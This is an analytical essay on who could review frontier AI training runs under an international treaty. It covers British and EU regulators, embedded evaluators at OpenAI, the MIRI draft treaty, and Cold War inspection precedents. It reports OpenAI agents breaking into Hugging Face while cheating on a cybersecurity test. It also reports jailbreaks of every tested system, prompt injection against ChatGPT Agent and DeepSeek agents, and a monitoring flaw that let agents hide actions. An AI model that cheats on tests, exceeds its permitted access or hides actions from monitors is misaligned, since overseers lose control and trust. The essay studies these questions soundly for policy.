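The most experienced reviewer of American models outside the United States is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Britain founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. By then it had a budget of about £66 million a year, and it soon had more than 100 technical staff. It recruited some of its leaders from the laboratories whose models it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. It has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 (about $190,000), which is more than nuclear and chemical inspectors earn but far less than the laboratories pay.

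The institute does not require British citizenship. Its advertisements have encouraged people of any nationality to apply, even if they don't meet the civil service's usual rules. Everyone it hires must pass a basic background check, and it strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, which normally requires three years' residence in Britain. Some posts need a higher clearance. As written, the residence rule is harder for an engineer arriving from California to meet than for a Chinese citizen who has just finished a doctorate in London.

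No British law obliges developers to submit their models, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how this works at one company. British testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some protections removed, and they reported more than a dozen weaknesses. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that nobody could exploit them, but it then combined them with a technique for feeding hostile instructions to the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

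The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers more companies. The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. Breaking one model's safeguards took them more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. The report named neither model, so the public could not tell which company's safeguards had been weak.

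A tester can find faults like these with a finished model and some help from its developer. The work reveals little about how the company trained the model, which is probably one reason American companies let a foreign government do it. It also does little to prepare testers to read a training plan and decide whether the run should begin.

### The EU AI Office and American tests of Chinese models

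The European Commission's AI Office has less testing experience than the British institute but much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Developers must keep documents describing the training process, data and computation, and hand them over on request. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

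These powers cover American and Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Switzerland's Apertus is a little below that line, and current frontier models are far above it. By late 2026 the office had held its new powers for only a few months, and it may be reluctant to start with a dispute over source code. The act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

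The Commission planned to staff the office with about 140 people, many of whom would work on policy or research funding rather than test models. EU employment rules normally require staff to be citizens of a member state, so the office excludes American, Chinese and British citizens without singling out any country. The office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, including members of a scientific panel. The Commission planned for up to 60 panel members and reserved about 80 percent of the places for citizens of the EU and its closest partners, such as Norway, leaving at most a dozen for people from elsewhere.

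An advantage of the EU's approach for an international body is that no government has to call another's citizens untrustworthy. But China would not see the reviewers as neutral, because 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to NATO.

The American government can test many Chinese models without permission because developers such as DeepSeek publish their weights. In September 2025 CAISI ran several DeepSeek models on its own computers. It found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their tasks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that the department would have publicized results favorable to DeepSeek as quickly.

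Published weights also leave out most of what a review team would need, including the training code, the data and the record of failed experiments, and they appear only after the run is over. DeepSeek claimed that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI could use the weights to test that claim, but not to learn whether DeepSeek's next run was safe. Chinese testers have even less access, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

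### Outside researchers inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Until 2026, most outside assessors could only query a model, often in a hurry. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio received four, NPR reports, although 20 are often necessary according to the standard it follows.

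In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. After this accident, OpenAI gave deeper access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research so they could investigate. Both organizations are nonprofits in Berkeley, California, that study how AI systems might escape human control.

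Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes the conditions the researchers worked under. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, which became six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. After OpenAI commented on their draft, they changed its structure, emphasis and tone, but said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that, while writing, they had considered that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. Inspectors with a treaty right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

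Even these specialists could not read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A review body would face the same shortage of reading time whatever its reviewers' nationality.

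METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents between July 21 and August 11. They each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, and a possible way for coding agents to get around security limits. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had cut from it.

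The exercise with the two researchers is good evidence that outsiders find more when they can read internal code and talk to staff. Its security rules resemble those in the MIRI draft treaty, and neither set covers what reviewers remember afterward.

### The September pledges and the fight over publication

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published a list of demands, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to see whatever the company's own senior risk assessors can see, speak to staff alone, and be protected from retaliation. They also want evaluators to control what they publish, apart from temporary redactions to protect things like trade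 secrets and security, and to have no other significant business with the company. More than 200 researchers had signed by October, including Miles Brundage and Robert Trager, who have both written about international verification.

None of the five conditions concerns nationality. The signatories were worried about evaluators who depend on the company they evaluate, and they were writing about American companies that mostly hire American or British evaluators. A treaty would need rules on evaluators' loyalty to their countries as well as to the companies.

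Anthropic's first choice of reviewer was Faculty, a British AI company now owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic had run a joint business group since December 2025, which conflicts with the signatories' condition on other business. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

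The companies were meanwhile negotiating over what evaluators could publish. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

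This arose from a fear that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. These American companies were guarding against people who might go to work for a nearby competitor, so a review body could expect similar demands even if it sent no Chinese reviewers to the United States.

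The second measure would be difficult for a small international body. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. If each expert could review only one developer at a time, a body with ten experts could assign two to each of five developers. Those two would also be less likely to recognize a fault that had appeared at another developer.

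### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and the two sides still disagree about why. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says a manager blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang wrote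 that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in an open letter, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization.

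OpenAI has not published its evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a rule, or whether the company would have enforced it against less critical employees. Balesni and Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the assessors the company chose in November.

The dispute matters for an international body because its reviewers would depend on employees to explain what a file means or mention a problem that nobody wrote down. An employee who risks dismissal for saying too much to an American nonprofit would take a greater risk by being frank with a Chinese reviewer, and might also break export rules. A treaty that gave reviewers a right to interview staff would have to specify what staff could disclose and protect them for disclosing it.

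### What OpenAI's assessors can see

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. Apollo Research, founded in London, specializes in detecting models that secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a Californian nonprofit, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, analyzes what happens inside a model as it works.

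OpenAI gives assessors access that is deep by earlier standards. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company lists checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Most of these also appear in the MIRI draft treaty. But OpenAI decides how much of each an assessor needs.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
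|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
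| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assignment comes closest to a review of a frontier training run. METR can query checkpoints from reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training), read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities. But OpenAI still decides whether a run goes ahead, while reviewers under the draft treaty could stop a run by refusing to sign.

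Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

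UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. The intellectual property exception is serious, since it could cover any new training method.

Apollo will publish two reports. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact some other way. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken the evidence for its conclusions. An international body could let its reviewers make the same kinds of disclosures, so that other governments would at least learn where a host had kept the reviewers from reaching a judgment. Swiss and Swedish inspectors in Korea similarly reported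 the limits on their access in 1955.

Critics complained that this was not the access Altman had promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as voluntary and useful but agreed that they fell short of the pledge.

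Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team. This gives it something like the power that states have over IAEA inspectors. It could turn down a Chinese citizen or a critic without having a published rule about either. OpenAI would also have to consider American export rules on showing controlled code to foreigners, which are more likely to be a problem for Apollo, with its London roots, than for METR.

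### Ties to London, Washington and the laboratories

China would have good reason not to accept most of these reviewers as neutral. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, became the institute's interim director in 2025. GCHQ has shared intercepted communications with the American National Security Agency since the 1940s. A Chinese laboratory would be unwise to assume that the institute would never pass on what it learns from developers, though none of this shows that it does. When OpenAI explained why it cooperates with the British and American governments' testers, it praised "allied governments" and their expertise in national security.

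China does accept the institute in a less sensitive role. The institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks whose contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. China also signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. But the report draws on published evidence, so editing it doesn't give the British secretariat access to Chinese secrets.

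METR, Redwood, Transluce and Goodfire all have their headquarters in California. American donors also pay for much of the nonprofit work. In 2024, for example, the Audacious Project, a funding program run by the American organization TED, raised about $17 million for METR. Apollo Research said in an older description of its work that the British institute had hired it to develop tests for deception and that it belonged to a consortium set up by the American institute. Beijing would probably regard Apollo as a contractor to both governments.

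Links to the companies are just as common. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with AI laboratory staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, NPR reports. It takes no payment from the companies but uses their models for free. Goodfire's ties are commercial. Anthropic bought a small stake in it in 2025, and OpenAI later considered buying it outright for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz. OpenAI is therefore letting a firm partly owned by its main competitor look inside its models, apparently because it values the firm's skill enough to accept the risk of a leak.

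Robin Bloomfield, a British safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies during their careers. If so, a rule against any past connection with these companies would disqualify most qualified reviewers. Requiring disclosure and banning current payments would be more practical.

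Countries with fewer ties to Washington have little experience reviewing frontier models. Singapore is the most plausible exception. It has an AI safety institute and takes part in joint tests with Britain, the United States and others. In 2025 it also brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. The United Arab Emirates has money and has trained large models, but its main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. China may therefore expect the company to side with the United States under pressure.

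### Crypto AG and the Swiss flag

Switzerland would be an obvious place to look for neutral reviewers, but it was also home to the best-documented abuse of a neutral reputation. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein and had the machines designed so that the two agencies could read the messages. More than 120 countries bought its equipment over the years, partly because it came from a neutral country.

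The journalist Greg Miller revealed the details in *The Washington Post* in 2020, using a secret CIA history of the operation. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept the company until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had benefited from it.

Most of Crypto's employees knew nothing of this, so vetting them for honesty would not have exposed it. Some engineers noticed that the encryption was oddly weak. In the 1970s one of them, Peter Frutiger, corrected faults in Syria's machines, and the chief executive dismissed him after the Americans complained that they could no longer read the traffic. Customers without the engineers' expertise kept trusting the machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought any because they suspected the company had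 Western ties.

Crypto AG is weaker evidence against neutral inspectors than against neutral suppliers. Nobody has shown that the Swiss officers in Korea deceived either side, and a company is much easier to buy than a government. But a neutral review team would depend on computers, software and perhaps an AI system that reads secret code. If it bought these from a company registered in Zug or Singapore, the team would learn little from the address about who owned the company or designed the product. The British and Norwegian practice of joint design and random inspection offers better protection, if both powers have experts who can find a deliberate weakness.

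The case also makes a Chinese objection to a Swiss or Singaporean reviewer more reasonable than American officials might think. They could make the same argument about a neutral state that relies heavily on Chinese investment. A treaty could ask reviewers and their suppliers to disclose their funding, ownership and previous work for either government. That would have revealed Apollo's contract with the British institute, but not an owner hidden behind a Liechtenstein foundation.

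### The nationality cap on the UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or the same affiliation. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four seats between them, or 10 percent, far below their share of published AI researchers.

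The cap on affiliation is also useful, because it stops one university or company from supplying several members of different nationalities. But neither cap covers members' past employers or research funding, so two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians could all serve together even if they had trained at the same Californian laboratory.

China has accepted a cap that allows it no more seats on the panel than any other country. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, though mainly because it opposes giving the United Nations a role in governing AI. The panel summarizes research and has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a file, so a shortage of members with frontier experience does limited harm. A review body of 100 people with a proportional cap would have at most five American and five Chinese members. That might be enough to put one of each on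 several reviews at a time, if each country let the other's citizens in.

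## Proposals for American and Chinese inspectors at each other's laboratories

A review body that copied the UN panel's cap would include a few Americans and Chinese among many others. Two proposals go much further and have each leading AI power send inspectors into the other's laboratories. In the MIRI draft treaty, inspectors from both powers must approve a training run before it starts. The second proposal, whole-lab inspection, would let each power's inspectors see almost everything a rival company does. Both proposals assume that inspectors will report to their governments, so nobody has to guess about their hidden loyalties. But each power would expose its methods to the government best able to use them.

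### Two signatures before a run

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors visit the facility where a training run will take place and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Training cannot begin until both sides have agreed in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and the article does not require it to give a reason.

At an American laboratory, one of the two signatures comes from an American inspector, so the Chinese inspector is the only outside check. In a third country, both inspectors would be outsiders. A French developer, for example, would need permission from the American and Chinese governments, whose companies are its strongest competitors, and France would have no inspector with a vote.

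The approved list limits the secrets an inspector could learn. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's international inspectorate, maintains the list, and either power can veto additions. A developer must therefore reveal a new technique to both governments before using it. If an American training run followed the rules, a Chinese inspector there would find only techniques China already knew about. The inspector could still learn the data mixture and the settings, but probably not one of Amodei's $100 million secrets.

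That protection works because the draft is meant to stop progress. A body that approved frontier runs would constantly have to deal with new methods, and developers would have to hand over their best ideas before they could profit from them.

Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the facility, but Article X weakens this rule. It requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Because the host's report on a run must include all the training code and data, the body might have to send both governments files that its inspectors may not remove. The body has arguably not received the code and data if its staff read them on site and keep no copy, but this is less clear if they read them through a remote link, which Article IV also allows.

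Article XIII is stricter about test results. It allows the body to give governments a summary, but no state gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. The two articles conflict, and negotiators would have to choose between them.

### How the shared body and the two governments divide the work

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The council would need consensus to act, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Article III, which sets up both organizations, has no rule about the nationality of the technical body's staff. Each power would also run its own verification effort, drawing on its intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues believe that neither government would rely on anyone else's analysis, so the shared body would mainly set standards, collect information and pass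 it on.

| Task | Technical body | American and Chinese governments |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run | Examines code and data; can deny the run if it gets too little access | Inspectors from both must sign |
| Pause a run | Can order a pause | Either can veto the order |
| Test models | Runs the tests | May receive a summary of the results |
| Interview researchers | Coordinates the interviews | Conduct them; the researcher's home state may sit in |
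| Inspect a suspected secret site | Keeps lists of approved inspectors | Both must agree to the inspection |
| Judge whether a state is complying | Supplies information | Each reaches its own conclusion |

A veto blocks a training run if used before the run starts, but once the run is under way, a veto can block a pause. The United States could therefore keep an American run going even if the technical body had seen worrying behavior.

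Inspections of suspected secret sites have a similar weakness. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and each country can receive up to 20 such visits a year, but the council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block any inspection on their own territory. A country that agreed to a visit could still object to members of the team, because the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve them. In Korea, the Polish and Czechoslovak members had a similar power to stop inspections of the North.

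The draft therefore sets strict rules for developers who declare their training runs but is weak against a power that hides one. To detect hidden runs, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on satellites, on spies and on whistleblowers, to whom states would offer asylum. If these revealed a secret project, the draft would allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

After the spying scandal in Iraq, the United Nations adopted a rule that its second inspectorate there would accept intelligence from governments but give them none. The MIRI draft instead has information flow in both directions. This makes a secret channel like the one in Iraq less necessary, but it also leaves the host with no assurance that what the inspectorate learns will stay within it.

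Under the draft, the technical body could use more automatic monitoring at sensitive data centers and let foreign inspectors see less. But American and Chinese auditors could be resident at organizations that are especially likely to do banned research. Whole-lab inspection would put resident inspectors in every leading laboratory.

### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposed on August 5 that American and Chinese inspectors work at each other's laboratories. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The article argues that human inspectors could already check whether the United States and China were complying with a slowdown deal. Skeptics say this would require tamperproof monitoring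 devices that may take years to develop.

The United States and China would each send inspectors to work inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centers, question employees, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would have read-only access to all files, which the article compares to what a company's chief information security officer can see. The article also claims that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so opening the records to inspectors would mostly require granting permissions.

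Inspectors with this access could enforce rules that nobody can check by counting chips. They could sort a company's computing jobs by size, ask what the largest were for, and find out whether AI systems were doing AI research without human supervision. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, or allow further training for medicine but not for general ability. Brundage calls the difficulty they would be solving a "last mile problem". He thinks an inspectorate could track the ten largest data centers but would struggle to notice if a company switched off a safety feature because it was slowing automated research. Inspectors who could read the engineers' messages might notice such a change.

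There would be a great deal of material to read. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If each employee sent 50 messages a day and each message took ten seconds to read, the reading would take about 700 hours a day, which is full-time work for nearly 90 people. Code and logs, which are longer and harder to read, would add to this.

AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to pick out what deserves a closer look. But a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust an agent built by the company under inspection, and an American company would be unlikely to want a Chinese model reading its messages. Agents were also unreliable readers in the Hugging Face investigation.

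Even the United States and China would find it hard to recruit enough skilled inspectors. Posting 30 at each of five rival companies would require 150 from each country. According to Scher and colleagues, David Luan, who headed an Amazon research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Most inspectors would not need to be that skilled, but every team would need one or two people who were nearly that skilled, and each country would be taking those people from its own laboratories.

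Resident inspectors see only the laboratories where they are stationed. To rule out hidden laboratories, AI Frontiers proposes auditing the few companies that make advanced chips, comparing their output with the chips in declared data centers, and using satellite images and electricity records to look for discrepancies.

### How much rivals already know

An obvious objection is that inspectors would carry secrets home, but AI Frontiers argues that official access would change little because states can already steal them. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs to colleagues on internal message boards. Governments can bribe or threaten insiders, hack a company's network or hide spyware in its hardware. On this view, a power that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival even without inspections.

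The article names no thefts, but some are public. In July 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company did not believe a foreign government was involved. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year.

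Both cases support the claim that theft is possible, even at large companies with professional security staff. They are weaker evidence that a rival gets everything. Ding's files mostly concerned the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, which are useful to a competitor but don't explain how to train a better model. Successful thefts are also the least likely to become public, so known cases can't show how much has been lost.

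Staff movement is easier to measure. People change jobs often in this industry, but mostly between American companies, so methods spread more within California than to China. Only one in ten of the Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed had moved to a Chinese institution after six years. But senior people do go, including Wu Yonghui, who left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. What they know starts to go out of date when they leave, whereas a resident inspector would learn about new work as it happened.

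The lag between American and Chinese models gives a rough limit on what remains secret. Estimates from DeepSeek and from Scher and colleagues range from three to six months. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is a factor of √3, or about 1.7, over six months. So if methods explained the entire lag, a Chinese laboratory would need about 1.7 times as much computation as an American one to get the same result.

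The true difference in methods could be smaller, because part of the lag must come from Chinese laboratories having fewer advanced chips. It could also be larger. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which can make a model stronger than its developer's methods alone would. Much of the knowledge is in published papers, and DeepSeek's researchers, most of them trained in China, probably worked out a good deal for themselves, so the short lag does not show that China stole anything.

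On average, AI Frontiers seems to be about right, and there isn't much left to leak. But some secrets matter far more than others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the basic design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. At threefold a year, that equals about 1.8 years of ordinary progress. Google published the design in 2017. A company that found something comparable today would probably keep it secret, and an inspector who read its code would be among the first outsiders to know.

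### What official access would add

An inspector would get more useful secrets from a company than a thief would. Thieves take what they can reach, often without knowing whether it works, while inspectors could follow a method from the first proposal to the final test results, ask its inventor to explain it, and read about the failed attempts. Amodei considers this kind of know-how harder to steal than a simple idea.

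The access could also make later thefts easier. An inspector who sees what a company's head of security sees would learn where the model's weights are stored, who can open the files, and which alarms go off when somebody tries. No inspector can memorize the weights, but one could easily remember how a company protects them. Read-only access stops an inspector from altering anything during the inspection, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from using the inspector's description a month later. A treaty could reduce this danger by excluding security systems from the inspection, but a company could then hide things in them.

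The exchange would be unequal. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights and describe their methods, while the leading American companies do neither for their best models. An American inspector in Shenzhen would therefore learn fewer new techniques than a Chinese inspector in San Francisco. But Washington would learn whether Chinese laboratories were keeping to the agreement, which it can't learn from published papers. Whether that is worth giving away more techniques than it gains depends on how dangerous one thinks an unsupervised Chinese training run would be.

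Supporters of whole-lab inspection can reasonably reply that a stolen method is worth less in a slowdown, because foreign inspectors in the thief's own laboratories would see it in use. China could not easily train a model with an American technique while Americans were reading the training logs. That protection would end if the agreement collapsed. Both sides would keep what their inspectors had learned, and China would probably have learned more.

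### Missile inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

Rival powers have stationed inspectors at each other's weapons plants before, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by the American company Hercules.

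Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it kept making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and in some cases x-ray it. Scher and colleagues point out that the inspectors could not enter the trucks or the plant. They checked what left the factory and saw almost nothing of how it was made. A missile's length and weight also don't depend on who measures them, so the two sides could agree in advance on what would count as a violation.

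This is encouraging evidence that rival nationals can work at a sensitive site for long periods, through bad relations and even the collapse of the host state. It is much weaker evidence about inspectors who read code. AI Frontiers argues that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But a work log may teach inspectors how to build a better AI model, a risk that has no equivalent in counting warheads.

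The nearest AI equivalent of the Votkinsk gate would be a team outside a data center measuring its electricity, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think these measurements would give clues to what the chips were doing but not enough assurance. They would add cameras, devices on the chips, inspectors inside the building, or a combination.

START I, a later treaty signed in 1991, came a little closer to sharing methods. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. Each side could use the data to judge how well the other's missiles performed, roughly as a reviewer could use test scores to judge a model, but neither had to hand over its design drawings.

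### The case for an international staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who carries out inspections, using an Alva Myrdal Centre database of 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95 percent of the arrangements, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent.

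They recommend a new inspectorate with its own staff for an AI treaty with many members, rather than exchanges between pairs of states. They explain that mutual inspections are practical between two states but not among dozens. A neutral secretariat solves that problem, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The figures show what negotiators chose but not whether it worked, so the Korean armistice commission and the IAEA would both count regardless of their results. Even among treaties with many members, slightly more than half of the arrangements did not use an institution. An AI treaty is also hard to place in either group, because it might have 100 members while only two of them ran most of the important training. The MIRI draft fits that situation because it calls for worldwide membership but gives the signatures to two states.

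The database does show one advantage of institutions for a treaty that depends on monitoring chips. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have an AI treaty rely mainly on such monitoring and send people when the data looked wrong. An unexplained surge in computation would trigger an inspection automatically, without an accusation from any state. The MIRI draft lets a suspected power veto a visit to its own secret site, and an automatic trigger would prevent this, provided that the treaty gave the host no veto over the trigger.

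Brundage's case for a highly international staff rests instead on whether anyone would believe the inspectors. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about a training run, each would look like their government's advocate, much as the Swiss and the Poles did in Korea, and a third country would have no independent account to rely on.

Brundage doesn't claim that credibility is enough. He wrote during the fighting over Iran, which was happening even though, in his view, nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. He also doesn't say how a body could have a staff that is both highly international and expert when two countries have so much of the expertise.

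In their report for the Oxford Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues offer a compromise on access. Assessors, who could be international staff or rival nationals, would examine sensitive material in controlled rooms, where the host could limit what they brought in, record which files they opened and check what they took out. The rooms would do much more to stop assessors from taking files than from remembering what they read, but would at least keep them away from the rest of the company. Assessors could therefore judge only what the company put in the room, whereas inspectors with access to the whole laboratory could find an experiment that nobody had mentioned.

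### What the US–China dialogue has covered

The two governments began official talks on AI under the current American administration in September 2026, as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House said that both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

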